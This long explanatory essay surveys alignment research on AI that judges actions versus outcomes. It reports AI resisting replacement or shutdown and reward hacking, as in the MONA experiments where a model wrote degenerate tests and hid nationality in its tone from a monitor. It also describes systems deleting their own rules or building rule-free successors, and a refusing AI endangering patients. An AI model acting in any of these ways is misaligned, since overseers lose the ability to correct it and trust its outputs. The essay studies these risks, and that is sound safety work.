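D'Alessandro can reply that several philosophers already defend the second version, a duty to violate a few rights now if this is necessary to avoid violating more later. He also discusses an AI that expects people to replace it with a more obedient successor. It might see the successor as a corrupted version of itself, as a separate being whose actions it is responsible for, or as an unrelated system. In the first two cases, it seems to have a reason to prevent the replacement, and therefore to resist correction. Here too, it has that reason only if it acts to prevent later wrongs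 as well as to avoid wrongdoing now.

In D'Alessandro's other main route to catastrophe, the AI is again trying to change a total, because it also prefers that *other people* do less wrong. It might then persuade a small group of leaders that having children is immoral, which needn't involve breaking any of its own rules.

His argument is therefore stronger against the deontological theories that philosophers defend than against choosing actions without regard to outcomes. Many of these theories give an agent some reason to prevent future wrongs, and a rule about harm requires forecasts in any case. If the AI has no concern for future wrongs, the main danger left in the moderate version is that it refuses to act, which could still be deadly if it were running a hospital's ventilators.

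D'Alessandro also explains why a doctrine might be riskier in a machine than in a person. Most people who learned that their favourite moral theory supported human extinction would take this as strong evidence against the theory, but we can't rely on an AI to have the same doubts.

*Contractualist* deontology judges actions by principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and many versions forbid seriously harming people without their consent. Nobody can consent to being born, so the case against having children also applies here. D'Alessandro points out that the AI has to decide which objections are reasonable, so this kind of deontology may not be safer just because few people would accept a principle that required human extinction. If the AI is completely certain of its principles and thinks they imply that having children is wrong, it may dismiss human objections as irrational. Much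 of this danger comes from the AI's certainty, which isn't part of contractualism. He adds that at least one contractualist philosopher sees no obvious moral objection to voluntary extinction, so a very persuasive AI might talk people into it without doing anything wrong by its own standards.

*Non-aggregative* deontology denies that the number of victims matters in itself, so on this view a million deaths are no worse than one. Its supporters disagree about what to do when someone can save either a large group or a small one. One proposal is to toss a coin weighted by the size of the groups. D'Alessandro applies this to a choice between human extinction and the loss of half the population. The weights are two to one, so extinction has a one-in-three chance, compared with one in two for a fair coin. Another proposal is always to save the larger group, but he finds that this doesn't settle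 how to compare different kinds of harm.

Of the three kinds, this one is closest to the act-by-act machine's indifference. The AI doesn't have to plan, gain power, resist replacement or bring about the terrible choice, but it could make that choice disastrously if someone had put it in charge.

### A dangerous answer from a system that wants nothing

A system that acts on the world only by answering questions can also endanger people. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) tells a story about a text-predicting model that is very good at answering questions but has no wants, no memory between answers and no plans of its own. Its owner asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and it tells him to buy them online. He asks for a better way, and it gives him a short program to run.

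The program prompts the model for a list of ideas, then for code to carry out each one, and runs all the code. Each prompt goes to a fresh copy of the model. The model does not aim to become an agent, but the program would act as one if the owner ran it, because it repeatedly searches for ways to achieve a goal.

In the ending that the essay presents as real, the owner reads the program, decides not to run it and gets on with his day. Had he run it, the essay suggests, the code might have crashed or placed a lot of unwanted orders. In the worst case, some copies of the model detect that their efforts are badly coordinated and write programs to coordinate them. These programs spread to other computers and improve themselves until the system is powerful enough to kill everyone. This is fiction, and the worst case depends on a long series of successes by untested code. The more modest claim,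 that a system can write a plan for an agent without being an agent itself, depends only on the first few steps.

According to the essay, a model that is extremely good at general tasks can find dangerous solutions, and agents are an effective way of carrying them out. Those solutions are still available if the model wants nothing. In one variation, the owner forbids the model to call itself, and it suggests using a different model. In another, it only gives advice about a paperclip factory, and its advice leads to self-replicating machines that somebody could turn into a weapon.

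The model doesn't ignore outcomes entirely. According to the essay, it had to consider what the program would do to judge whether the program was a good answer. The equivalent in the tower is a machine that likes writing good instructions for ringing the bell. It has to predict which methods would ring the bell, and what it writes depends on those predictions. But it doesn't care whether anyone follows the instructions, and it would write the same ones for a demolished tower.

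That indifference does protect the owner. As the essay acknowledges, an intelligent agent that wanted him to run the program would make it hard for him to refuse, whereas this model does nothing further if he refuses. But the protection depends on the owner reading the program and understanding what it would do, and he loses it if he has set up his computer to run whatever the model writes.

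## Would a capable system stay indifferent to outcomes?

Many researchers doubt that a more capable system would stay indifferent to outcomes. They argue that an agent without a consistent ranking of outcomes wastes resources, that training for results produces planners, and that a capable system can rewrite its own preferences.

### A penny for the same slice

Yudkowsky sets out the argument about waste in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). A man prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He is about to get a mushroom slice, and pays one cent to have pineapple instead. The cook then offers to swap the pineapple for onion, and then the onion for mushroom, both at no charge, and he accepts each time. He ends up with mushroom, as he would have without any of the trades, but has one cent less. He has followed a *dominated strategy*, meaning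 that another strategy would have left him better off in some respect he cares about and worse off in none.

The same thing can happen less visibly when someone trades quantities of goods. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice starts with eight apples and one orange and makes three trades.

| Trade | Apples afterwards | Oranges afterwards | Apples per orange |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 8 | 1 | |
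| Gives 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Gives 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gives 1 orange for 3 apples | 5 | 1 | 3 |

In Yudkowsky's example, Alice buys two oranges for four apples each and sells them for two and three apples, which leaves her three apples short. No single value for an orange makes sense of all her trades. Yudkowsky claims that if an agent never wastes what it wants in this way, an observer can describe it as giving consistent values to everything it wants. When chance is involved, the description also includes probabilities, and the agent looks like a maximiser of expected utility. He adds that perfect consistency is usually impossible to compute, but a powerful AI whose mistakes are too subtle for humans to notice would still look consistent to them.

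The argument starts from what the agent wants. If Alice doesn't care about fruit, losing three apples doesn't matter to her. Yudkowsky acknowledges that logic alone can't show what anyone should value.

Suppose a thief rigs the act-by-act machine's rope so that each pull drops a coin from the machine's cash box into his bag. The machine pulls until the box is empty. It has lost nothing that it scores, and it made the highest-scoring movement at every step, though an onlooker might say that the thief has exploited it. Its preferences are also consistent, because it scores a pull at 1 and everything else at 0. Avoiding waste therefore gives it no reason to start caring about coins, bells or later pulls.

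### An egg and a wedding album

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes an earlier step in the argument. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he checks the theorems cited for it and finds that none of them proves what the argument requires. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, states that an agent's preferences can be represented as maximising expected utility exactly when they satisfy four axioms, but it doesn't mention dominated strategies. Another, the complete class theorem, does mention them, but it assumes two of the four axioms.

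Thornley concentrates on the axiom of *completeness*, which requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills will choose the first pot if it gains a dollar. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*, and an agent with such a gap violates completeness.

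An agent with a gap can avoid money pumps by never choosing anything that she likes strictly less than an option she has already turned down. Without this policy, she might swap the egg and dollar for the album, since she doesn't prefer either, and then swap the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar. The policy rules out the second swap, because she likes the egg alone less than the egg and dollar she gave up. Thornley shows that she never has to act against her preferences to follow this policy, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which trades are coming, and she can reason backwards from her later choices.

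Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends expected utility theory by constructing money pumps against agents who violate it. Thornley replies that Gustafsson's arguments for three of the theory's four axioms all assume the fourth, completeness. He also distinguishes Gustafsson's claim about what rationality requires from a prediction about what advanced machines will do.

One reader objected that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. Yudkowsky uses the phrase loosely, for any result showing that an agent avoiding a certain kind of waste will look consistent in a certain way. That is a fair defence of the phrase, but it doesn't supply the missing step from avoiding waste to maximising expected utility.

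But the woman with the egg still cares about outcomes. Thornley shows that a capable agent might lack a complete ranking of outcomes, but not that it might ignore them.

### Consistent on Monday and consistent on Tuesday

Carlsmith gives a reply that applies more directly to agents that judge actions. He separates two kinds of inconsistency. An agent may have circular preferences at one moment, like the man with the pizza, or its ranking may be consistent at each moment but change over time. The honest agent in his example ranks histories by Monday's lies on Monday and by Tuesday's lies on Tuesday. Carlsmith thinks the coherence theorems don't rule this out, since they don't refer to time.

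A machine whose ranking changes can still lose money. Suppose it has booked the blue rope for Friday. On Monday it ranks the red rope higher, so it pays a cent to change the booking. On Tuesday it ranks blue higher again and pays a cent to change it back. If it does this every week, it loses about a dollar a year. The act-by-act machine avoids even this loss, because on Monday it has no preference about Friday.

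Carlsmith argues that the size of such losses matters. People who want to be more successful usually gain more from energy and charisma than from becoming immune to clever sequences of bets. If a flaw costs a dollar a year, there is little pressure on the machine to fix it or on buyers to choose a machine without it.

Rules can cause larger losses than money pumps do, and Carlsmith thinks these are the serious worry. An agent that must make money without breaking the law will earn less, other things being equal, wherever it could break the law and get away with it. This loss is a result of the rule working as intended. If owners choose systems by profit alone, they will tend to choose the ones without the rule.

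AI Impacts similarly describes coherence as a force that pushes systems towards pursuing goals. This force might be too weak to change a system, and it can only act on a system that loses something it wants or that somebody replaces for performing badly. Any pressure on the act-by-act machine has to come from outside, most obviously from training.

### What a reward strengthens

Engineers usually train systems by rewarding results, such as winning a game or solving a problem, so one might expect training to favour systems that aim at results or at the reward itself.

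In 2022 Alex Turner argued against the second expectation. In his account, a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose an engineer presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot was processing information about rubbish and bins at the time, so the reward strengthens its tendencies to recognise rubbish, pick it up and put it away. The robot may later learn that the button causes these changes, but this knowledge gives it no motive to seize the button, because its training never strengthened any interest in the button.

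Turner also answered the argument that training must produce reward-seekers because it selects for high reward. He argued that training selects just as strongly for anything that reliably accompanies the reward. If a robot earns a reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training selects equally for seeking reward, reaching goals and approaching red things.

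A system rewarded only for results may still come to value actions. Suppose an engineer rewards a machine whenever the bell in the tower sounds, and only pulling the rope sounds it. Training then selects for pulling the rope exactly as strongly as for sounding the bell. The trained machine might be an outcome machine, but it might equally be an act-by-act or a reflex machine.

Turner limited his claim to *model-free policy gradient* methods, which adjust a network's behaviour directly after rewards and don't build an explicit model of the environment. A critic replied that the claim fails even for these methods, because they can produce a network that does model its environment. In his example, there are two levers, and only the left one gives a reward during training. A simple network with no memory learns to choose the left lever. If the reward is moved to the right lever after training,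 the network keeps choosing the left one.

A second network, trained with the same method, receives a record of its past rewards, and the payout sometimes switches from one lever to the other. Nobody changes the network after training. When the payout switches, the network chooses the wrong lever a few times, perhaps five, and then moves to the other one. It has learned to track the reward, although the training method contains no model of levers or payouts.

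The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The first network learned a fixed movement because it needed nothing more, while the second faced changes that a fixed movement couldn't handle. A machine trained in one unchanging tower might therefore learn only to pull. But one trained in thousands of towers, with ropes, pedals and hammers in different places, would do badly unless its behaviour depended on what made the bell sound. The critic adds that training can also have the opposite effect. Planning takes a lot of computation, so a system may replace it with a simpler habit wherever the habit works as well.

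Turner qualified his argument in 2025, acknowledging that he had not allowed for language models, which learn from text before reward training begins. They may already be able to think about reward by then, and the training may strengthen those thoughts. He says experiments have to settle the question.

### A goal for the task or a goal for good

Even a system that plans for results may not have a lasting goal. *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, an essay sceptical of the standard arguments for catastrophe, starts with a rat that has learned to walk three steps and press a lever. If an experimenter puts the rat six steps away and it walks six steps, it makes sense to say it is trying to reach the lever. According to the essay, training will probably make AI systems goal-directed in this sense, because users want assistants that get around obstacles.

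The arguments for catastrophe also require a system to aim at the same outcomes in every task, to keep aiming at them after the task ends, and to choose its actions mainly to bring them about. The essay calls this combination *consequentialist planning*. An assistant might spend one session setting reminders and moving appointments so that its user gets to a meeting next Thursday, and the next session on a scientific question. It plans ahead both times, but its goal comes from the request, and it may have no goal of its own that carries over.

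An engineer could build this into a bell machine by giving it a slot for a written order. With the order "sound the bell at noon" in the slot, the machine behaves like the outcome machine until noon. It stands still when the slot is empty. While it has an order, keeping the caretaker away from its switch may still help it carry out that order.

Carlsmith accepts that companies will want some AI systems to pursue results over years, and considers this the most serious reason to expect long-term goals. But he sees no strong commercial reason to build systems with goals that cover the whole future of the universe. He also points out that if long-term goals come from deliberate training, developers can choose to leave them out of some systems.

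### Sixteen snapshots of a language model

If rewarding results makes systems more interested in power and survival, the change might be visible during training. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) looked for this change in OLMo-3-7B-Think, a language model whose developers have released versions from many points in its training.

The model goes through three stages after its initial training on text. In the first, *supervised fine-tuning*, it imitates example answers. In the second, *direct preference optimisation*, it learns to favour better answers over worse ones. In the third, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program checks each answer, for instance by running code against tests, and rewards the model if the answer passes.

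Alparslan and colleagues gave 16 versions of the model the same 76 tasks from a test called InstrumentalEval. The tasks cover deception, hacking, self-copying, evading shutdown, hiding unwanted behaviour and pretending to be aligned. In one task, the model manages a project that has fallen behind because a team member is ill. It has to write a progress report for a boss who may replace it if he thinks the project will fail. Another language model, GPT-4o, scored each answer from 0 to 1 for signs of the tested behaviour, and answers scoring 0.5 or more counted as instrumental.

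| Version of the model | Answers that counted as instrumental |
|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% |
| After preference optimisation | 38.2% |
| RLVR, step 50 | 38.2% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1% |
| RLVR, step 600 | 31.6% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4% |
| RLVR, step 1,375 | 17.1% |
| Final release | 11.8% |

The rate rose, then fell well below where it began. Between the first and last versions, the model stopped giving instrumental answers on 13 tasks and started giving them on three. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone, although the paper reports the p-value for this comparison as 0.015 in its abstract and 0.009 in its main text. The rate for a larger model from the same family, with 32 billion parameters, fell from 35.5% to 22.4%, but Alparslan and colleagues tested only its first and last versions.

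The early rise is less certain than the later fall. Most of it came from preference optimisation, before the model had received any verifiable rewards. The peak at step 200 is 35 tasks, compared with 29 at the start of RLVR and 26 at step 175, so a few tasks could account for it. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of answers at the peak, compared with 88% for the final version.

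The size of the fall also depends on the measure. The share of instrumental answers roughly halved between the first version and the last, but the average score fell only from 0.30 to 0.22. The researchers cut off every answer at 1,024 tokens. If the later versions reasoned for longer before reaching a plan, this limit could have lowered their scores even if they were no less inclined towards instrumental behaviour.

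These findings count against the simple prediction that more training on results always produces more talk of power and deception, but they don't show what would happen if training rewarded other kinds of results. As Alparslan and colleagues note, a program that checks a maths answer gives a model little reason to acquire resources or avoid shutdown. Training that rewarded a system for running a business for a year might give it many reasons to do both. The test also measures what the model writes about imagined situations, so a lower score could mean that the model has learned not to express such reasoning.

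### Four machines and a screwdriver

A system that could edit its own program might change its preferences without further training. Suppose the caretaker offers to reprogram each bell machine to push instead of pull from now on. At this step, each machine can either pull or close its panel and lock him out.

The reflex machine has no preferences to protect. The act-by-act machine does nothing about the panel, just as it did nothing about the off switch, and keeps pulling while the caretaker changes its program. It would protect or change its own program only if the engineer had given a high score to locking the panel or turning a screwdriver.

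The lifetime machine locks the panel if it looks far enough ahead, but it protects its preference only as a means of getting pulls. Suppose its calculations are so slow that it can pull only at every second step, and the caretaker offers to replace its program with fixed wiring that pulls at every step. Fitting the wiring takes one step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two courses compare as follows:

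keep the program: 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.3

accept the wiring: 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 9

So the lifetime machine lets the caretaker turn it into a reflex machine, provided that it counts the pulls its body makes afterwards as its own. It accepts losing its goal of making pulls because the change will lead to more of them. The outcome machine would likewise accept any new program that made the bell ring more often, including one that valued only pulling.

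A reason to protect a preference may not be enough to make a system protect it. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* compares this with robbing a poorly guarded bank. Anyone who likes money has some reason to rob it, but most people have stronger reasons not to. Similarly, a system working on a short task might gain something by protecting its current goal, but too little to justify the effort or risk.

The least stable case is a system that combines an outcome goal with a rule about actions. Suppose the outcome machine has a rule against pulling the rope at night, and can ring the bell only with the rope. The rule keeps the bell silent for half the day, so deleting it would serve the machine's goal. The machine checks only whether each action is a pull at night, so it can open its own panel at noon and delete the rule without breaking it. It could also leave its own program alone and build a second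 machine without the rule.

Carlsmith raises the same problem about an AI system that won't lie but might create another that does. He replies that creating such a successor is itself a kind of misconduct, and that a method good enough to prevent resistance to shutdown could plausibly prevent this too. Byrnes suggests that ordinary concepts may already cover this case. For example, a man who builds a robot to murder his friend has been a bad friend, even though he doesn't do the killing himself. Byrnes isn't sure that this sense of responsibility would hold up against a determined search for loopholes.

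A system whose only preferences are about its present action has no internal push towards outcomes. But if a system also has a goal, the goal pushes it towards outcomes by giving it a reason to remove any rule about actions that doesn't also forbid the rule's own removal. Most useful systems would probably have both rules and a goal.

### Planners and trained dispositions

How much this instability matters depends on whether capable AI systems will mostly choose actions by reasoning about their consequences or mostly do what training has disposed them to do.

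Yudkowsky has said that some kind of consequentialist structure is central to explaining why humans are capable. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* found no crisp argument for this in his published dialogues, and assembled one from his remarks. On this argument, if a system reliably produces good answers, something inside it must be selecting them. To do useful work, this mechanism has to take account of what happens after the present task. Effective thinking consists of searching for states of the world that score well, so a capable system will have something close to a utility function. On this view, an assistant that simply follows instructions seems plausible only because nobody has described how it would work.

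The essay accepts weaker versions of the first two steps: there must be a mechanism, and it must take later effects into account. But the mechanism could select answers according to whether they do what the user requested in a helpful and harmless way. That standard stays the same in every conversation, although the outcomes it favours change with each request. The reply seems logically right, but it shows only that such a system is possible, not how often training would produce one.

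In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares also expect an AI system to have so many preferences that at least one will be open-ended, meaning the system could always satisfy it slightly better with more matter and energy. Carlsmith questions whether the system will have so many. He adds that even if it does, one open-ended preference gives it only some reason to take over the world, and an aversion to the necessary methods or the risk of failure might outweigh that reason. He thinks their argument assumes that a takeover would have almost no downside for the system, which may be true of a superintelligence but not of the weaker systems that will come first.

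Byrnes takes a position in between. He expects powerful AI to care about the future, because this is how difficult things get done, but thinks it could have other kinds of preference as well. An AI system that wants someone to *end up* with power might lock him away somewhere safe, gather power for itself and hand it over years later. A system that wants him to have power *continuously* can't do that, and it has a reason to let him correct it. A critic would call both preferences consequentialist, but the two systems would still treat him very differently.

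Other sceptics doubt that planning will dominate at all. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has objected to the assumption that AI models pursue one narrow goal in a clean, consequentialist way, and says his company's researchers have found them to be psychologically more complex. One defender of this view imagines two programming assistants. The first looks for the actions most likely to get the software written, and finds that taking over the world is one of them. The second has learned to do the kinds of things that produce good code. It can follow the argument for taking over the world and find no fault in it, but it isn't motivated to act on it, so it goes back to writing code.

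People could not have reached the Moon without reasoning from consequences, but experts in established fields often recognise the right move at once, while novices try to work it out and make mistakes. This suggests that trained dispositions will do best on work that resembles the training, and that planning becomes more valuable as the work gets less familiar. For example, a machine that has learned to ring bells in a thousand towers may be able to ring the next one without predicting what its actions will do, but it would need to predict them if the bell were underwater.

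Amodei's critics answer that a system without any tendency to seek power won't be strong enough for the most ambitious tasks. They add that if somebody did build a strong and safe system, somebody else could build a stronger one without the restriction, probably with less effort. The first claim is about what difficult tasks require, and examples from markets and war support it only indirectly, since the competitors there already wanted to win. The second could be true even if every system trained to judge its actions stayed exactly as it was made.

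## Can useful AI be built to judge actions rather than outcomes?

An AI system that reliably judges its own actions may still be of little use, because people want advanced AI largely for results they can't specify step by step. Marklund and colleagues give the example of curing cancer. A designer who doesn't know how to find a cure can still reward a system for the outcome of finding one. To reward the right actions instead, she needs someone or something that can recognise them.

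Some of the best actions are hard to recognise. When the program AlphaGo played the Go master Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder, and leading players understood only afterwards how good it was. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses this move to illustrate the trade-off. A judge who scored each move as AlphaGo made it would probably have marked this one down, and a program trained on those scores would probably not have played it. Rewarding wins was safe because the rules of Go define winning exactly. When a reward only approximates what people want, a baffling action may be very good or may exploit a mistake in the reward, and people can't always tell which.

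Proposals for AI that judges actions differ mainly in who supplies the knowledge of which actions are good.

### Copying a person or asking one

A machine trained by imitation gets that knowledge from recordings of what people did. Its engineer needs no theory of bell-ringing, because one is already implicit in a skilled ringer's movements. But the machine has nothing to copy for a kind of bell that nobody has rung.

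In 2014 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed *approval-directed agents*, which rely on a person's judgement instead of imitating her. The agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each available action if she considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. The overseer can consider consequences as far ahead as she likes, but the agent considers only the rating of its present action, so it has no reason to arrange for good ratings later.

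People can often recognise a good idea that they wouldn't have had themselves, so this agent can do more than an imitator. If the ringer has never thought of using a hammer but would approve of it on reflection, the agent will use one. But the agent's behaviour is only as good as the ringer's judgement, and an action that looks better than it is can get a high rating.

### Short-sighted learners and a far-sighted judge

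Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned a similar idea into a training method called *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*, or MONA. They designed it to prevent *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward in a way that its designer wouldn't want. Some hacks take several steps that earn the reward only in combination, and these can be harder to detect than single-action hacks because an early step can undermine the evaluation of a later one.

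Where an ordinary reinforcement learner counts expected later rewards, a MONA learner counts approval instead, so it chooses actions by

reward now + approval.

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. For example, if the bell rope is about to snap, pulling it earns a reward of 1 and no approval. Mending it earns no reward, but the overseer gives it an approval of 2 because she can see that it will allow many more pulls, so the machine mends the rope. Blocking the off switch would also allow many more pulls, but the overseer gives it no approval, so it scores 0. An ordinary far-sighted learner would learn the benefits of both mending and blocking without an overseer.

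Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA learner has an incentive to influence its present state, reward and approval, but not any later state or reward. An ordinary learner has an incentive to influence all of them. The MONA learner can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about what it is doing now, but not by preparing to mislead her later.

The researchers compared ordinary training with MONA in three artificial settings. In the first, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned one reward for tests that were valid and correct, and another for the number of tests its code passed. The two methods used the same rewards and differed only in that ordinary training let the reward for the code also influence how the model learned to write tests. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct tests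 that all had the same answer, so that trivial code would pass. The MONA-trained model earned less reward, but its code did better on high-quality held-back tests.

In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while whether the applicant's cash flow was positive predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode the nationality in its tone. It described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than a Welsh applicant's identical finances, and rejected the English applicant. The monitor detected almost none of this. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, this model's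 performance fell sharply, while the MONA-trained model's stayed about the same.

The third setting was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The learner earned 1 point for each box in the hole and lost 0.01 for each step, and the episode ended when the camera detected a box going in. A learner could cheat by pushing a box in front of the camera and then putting both boxes in the hole. Without discounting, this gives a higher score if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. The MONA learner, whose approval was calculated from a policy that didn't cheat, put one box in the hole, while learners that looked further ahead blocked the camera.

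These experiments support the mechanism, but only on a small scale. The two settings with language models had two steps each, and Farquhar and colleagues designed all three settings so that cheating over several steps would be rewarded. In the programming task, they told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement in training, and they think this affected what the model explored.

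### When approval depends on results

The protection depends on the overseer judging an action by whether it seems like a good idea, not by what it causes. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues let a second, frozen model make the decision and used the result as the approval for the rewritten text. The hidden signals returned because the first model learned to write in a tone that influenced the frozen one.

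Many kinds of approval fall between pure prediction and pure results. The most cautious overseer approves an action only if it would help her finish the task herself. A less cautious one predicts how useful the action will be to the AI, without watching what the AI does next. She could also consult a prediction market, but traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, which would raise the approval for a trick she doesn't know about. If she waits for the final result and calculates approval from it, she has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning.

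*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the contrast between the two kinds of training in the grid with the camera. It also introduced several ways of learning the approval signal, as a first step towards testing how the protection changes along this range.

Even with good approval, MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, for example, the model could write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps small enough that the overseer can evaluate them accurately and the system can't do unacceptable harm in a single step. These steps might have to be very small for a very capable system.

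MONA also removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning provides. A model may have learned to plan in some other way, and Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that short-sighted training might not prevent this. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, since it would probably reduce performance and people can still detect and correct most reward hacking. They developed it for systems whose strategies people can no longer follow.

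### Duties first, then results

Designers could also let a system pursue outcomes but forbid certain actions absolutely. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, argues that this would protect people when a system's goals are wrong. If an AI concludes that it should kill millions of people, it is much more likely to have the wrong goals than a good reason, so a ban on such killings should improve its behaviour.

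An absolute ban has trouble with risk, since almost any action has some tiny chance of killing someone. Barrington's rule has three steps:

1. For each action, calculate the expected weight of the duties it would violate.
2. Round that figure to the nearest multiple of some number n, which depends on the context, and keep only the actions with the least serious rounded violation.
3. Among those, choose the action with the highest expected value.

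Suppose each death counts as −1 and n is 0.1. A pull with a 1% chance of killing one person has an expected weight of −0.01, which rounds to 0, so the machine may pull if the ring is valuable enough. A 1% chance of killing thirty people has an expected weight of −0.3, which doesn't round to 0, so the machine must choose a safe alternative if it has one, however valuable the ring is. If Barrington's rule rounded small probabilities to 0 instead of small expected weights, the machine would ignore both risks.

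Rounding also stops the system from basing its choice on tiny differences in risk. If every option is dangerous and two of them come to −0.51 and −0.52, both round to −0.5, and the system can choose the one that does more good.

Barrington accepts an odd consequence of the rule. Ronnie points a revolver at Amber, and exactly one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the chamber in line is loaded, pulling the trigger will kill Amber, but not pulling it will let many other people die. If it is empty, pulling the trigger will only frighten her. Under the rule, the 1% risk of killing Amber rounds to 0, so with enough lives at stake Ronnie ought to pull the trigger. But he ought not to pull it if he knows the chamber is loaded, because his duty forbids killing her, or if he knows it is empty, because he would frighten her for nothing. No maximiser of expected value could have these preferences. Barrington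 finds them reasonable by the absolutist's own standards, because Ronnie's duty no longer applies when he is uncertain, but pulling the trigger might still save many lives.

This pattern could be dangerous in a machine. Ronnie has a reason not to check the chamber, because if he found it loaded, he could no longer save the others. A bell machine whose goal ranked a ring above a human life would also do better by its own standard if it didn't look down before pulling. The ban was meant to make machines with faulty goals like this safe, so the designers would also need to give the machine a duty to look.

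Small risks also add up. A hundred pulls, each with an independent 1% chance of killing someone, have a 63% chance of causing at least one death, even though the risk of each pull alone rounds to 0. Barrington suggests rounding more finely as the system takes more risks, so it must keep a record of its past actions.

Barrington describes two ways to train such a system. One is to punish it for taking an unacceptable risk even when the result is good. For example, it would lose reward for prescribing a painkiller with a 50% chance of killing the patient, even if the drug cured the headache. The other is to build two modules, one that looks for valuable actions and one that vetoes those that risk too serious a violation. To keep the system under human control, he would give it duties not to interfere with its off switch and to shut down when someone presses it, though it could still prefer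 that nobody did.

### Advice without action

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed avoiding the problem by building a system that doesn't act. Their "Scientist AI" would generate theories to explain the data it receives and answer questions with probabilities based on those theories. Training would reward it for explaining the data well, not for what its answers bring about. It could predict events decades ahead without trying to influence them.

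People could use the Scientist AI's answers in their own research, which might help with problems such as finding a cure. They could also use it as a guardrail, by asking how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm and blocking the action if the probability is too high. This is much like Barrington's veto module. But if someone wants an AI to carry out a project over several years, the Scientist AI can only advise on the project or monitor the agent that does the work.

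### Pursuing a result because someone asked for it

Carlsmith still wants agents that can carry out long projects. The AI he describes takes only actions that follow its instructions, but those instructions may be to achieve a result, such as making money for the next ten years. The AI then plans ahead and works around obstacles as any effective agent would.

He calls this pursuit of results "constitutively instrumental". Trying to make the money is what following this instruction consists of, just as moving a bishop is part of playing chess rather than a cause of the game. The AI doesn't value the money for its own sake or as a means to some later effect, such as praise from its owner. If the owner cancels the project, making more money no longer counts as following instructions, so the AI has no reason to continue.

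The AI also has to reject what Carlsmith calls rogue options, such as resisting shutdown, copying itself to other computers without permission or taking power from people. It rejects these because of the kind of action they are, even when they would help with its task. Carlsmith accepts that a long project gives the AI some reason to seek power, so its aversion to rogue actions has to outweigh that reason.

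Carlsmith disagrees with Barrington about how strong that aversion should be. He advises against absolute prohibitions, because a system that puts one duty above everything may focus excessively on minimising the chance of violating it, and because two absolute duties can conflict. Barrington's rounding solves much of the first problem, although someone still has to choose n. Carlsmith would give each rule a large but finite weight. If the weight is too small, the AI will break the rule when enough is at stake, and if it is too large, the AI will be too cautious to be useful.

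Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, released in January 2026, includes a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping anyone make weapons capable of mass casualties. (Carlsmith wrote his essay shortly before he was due to join Anthropic, and speaks in it only for himself.) The constitution frames these *hard constraints* as limits on Claude's own actions, not as goals for it to promote. Claude must never assist a biological attack, but it isn't required to do whatever would prevent one. It can therefore satisfy all the constraints by refusing, so they don't conflict. Anthropic accepts that a constraint may occasionally forbid an action that would have prevented something worse. It also reserves the constraints for flagrant cases and leaves uncertain ones to Claude's judgement, so a remote chance of contributing to harm doesn't trigger them.

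The designs differ in how far ahead the system itself looks when it chooses an action.

| Design | What it judges | Source of the standard | How far ahead the system looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Match with a human's action | Records of what people did | One action |
| Approval-directed agent | The action | An overseer's considered opinion | One action |
| MONA | The action and its immediate reward | An overseer's forecast, plus the reward | One step |
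| Absolutist AI | Risk of violating a duty, then expected value | Duties and a goal from its designers | As far as its goal extends |
| Scientist AI | How well a theory explains the data | The data | Any distance, but only to predict |
| Carlsmith's instruction-follower | Whether the action follows instructions | The people who instruct it | As far as the instructions require |

Absolutist AI and Carlsmith's instruction-follower can do the most without supervision, but they also combine rules about actions with a search for results.

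### The nearest permitted route

The main objection to restraining a strong outcome goal with rules is that the system will look for the best action the rules permit, which may be almost as bad as the ones they forbid. Researchers call this the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem. For example, an outcome machine with a rule against pulling the rope at night can tie a string to the rope at dusk and pull the string at midnight. If the engineer forbids strings, it can throw stones at the bell.

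The problem gets worse as the number of harmful routes grows. If a rule has a 95% chance of recognising and blocking each route, independently of the others, it has an 86% chance of blocking them all when there are three, but only a 0.6% chance when there are 100.

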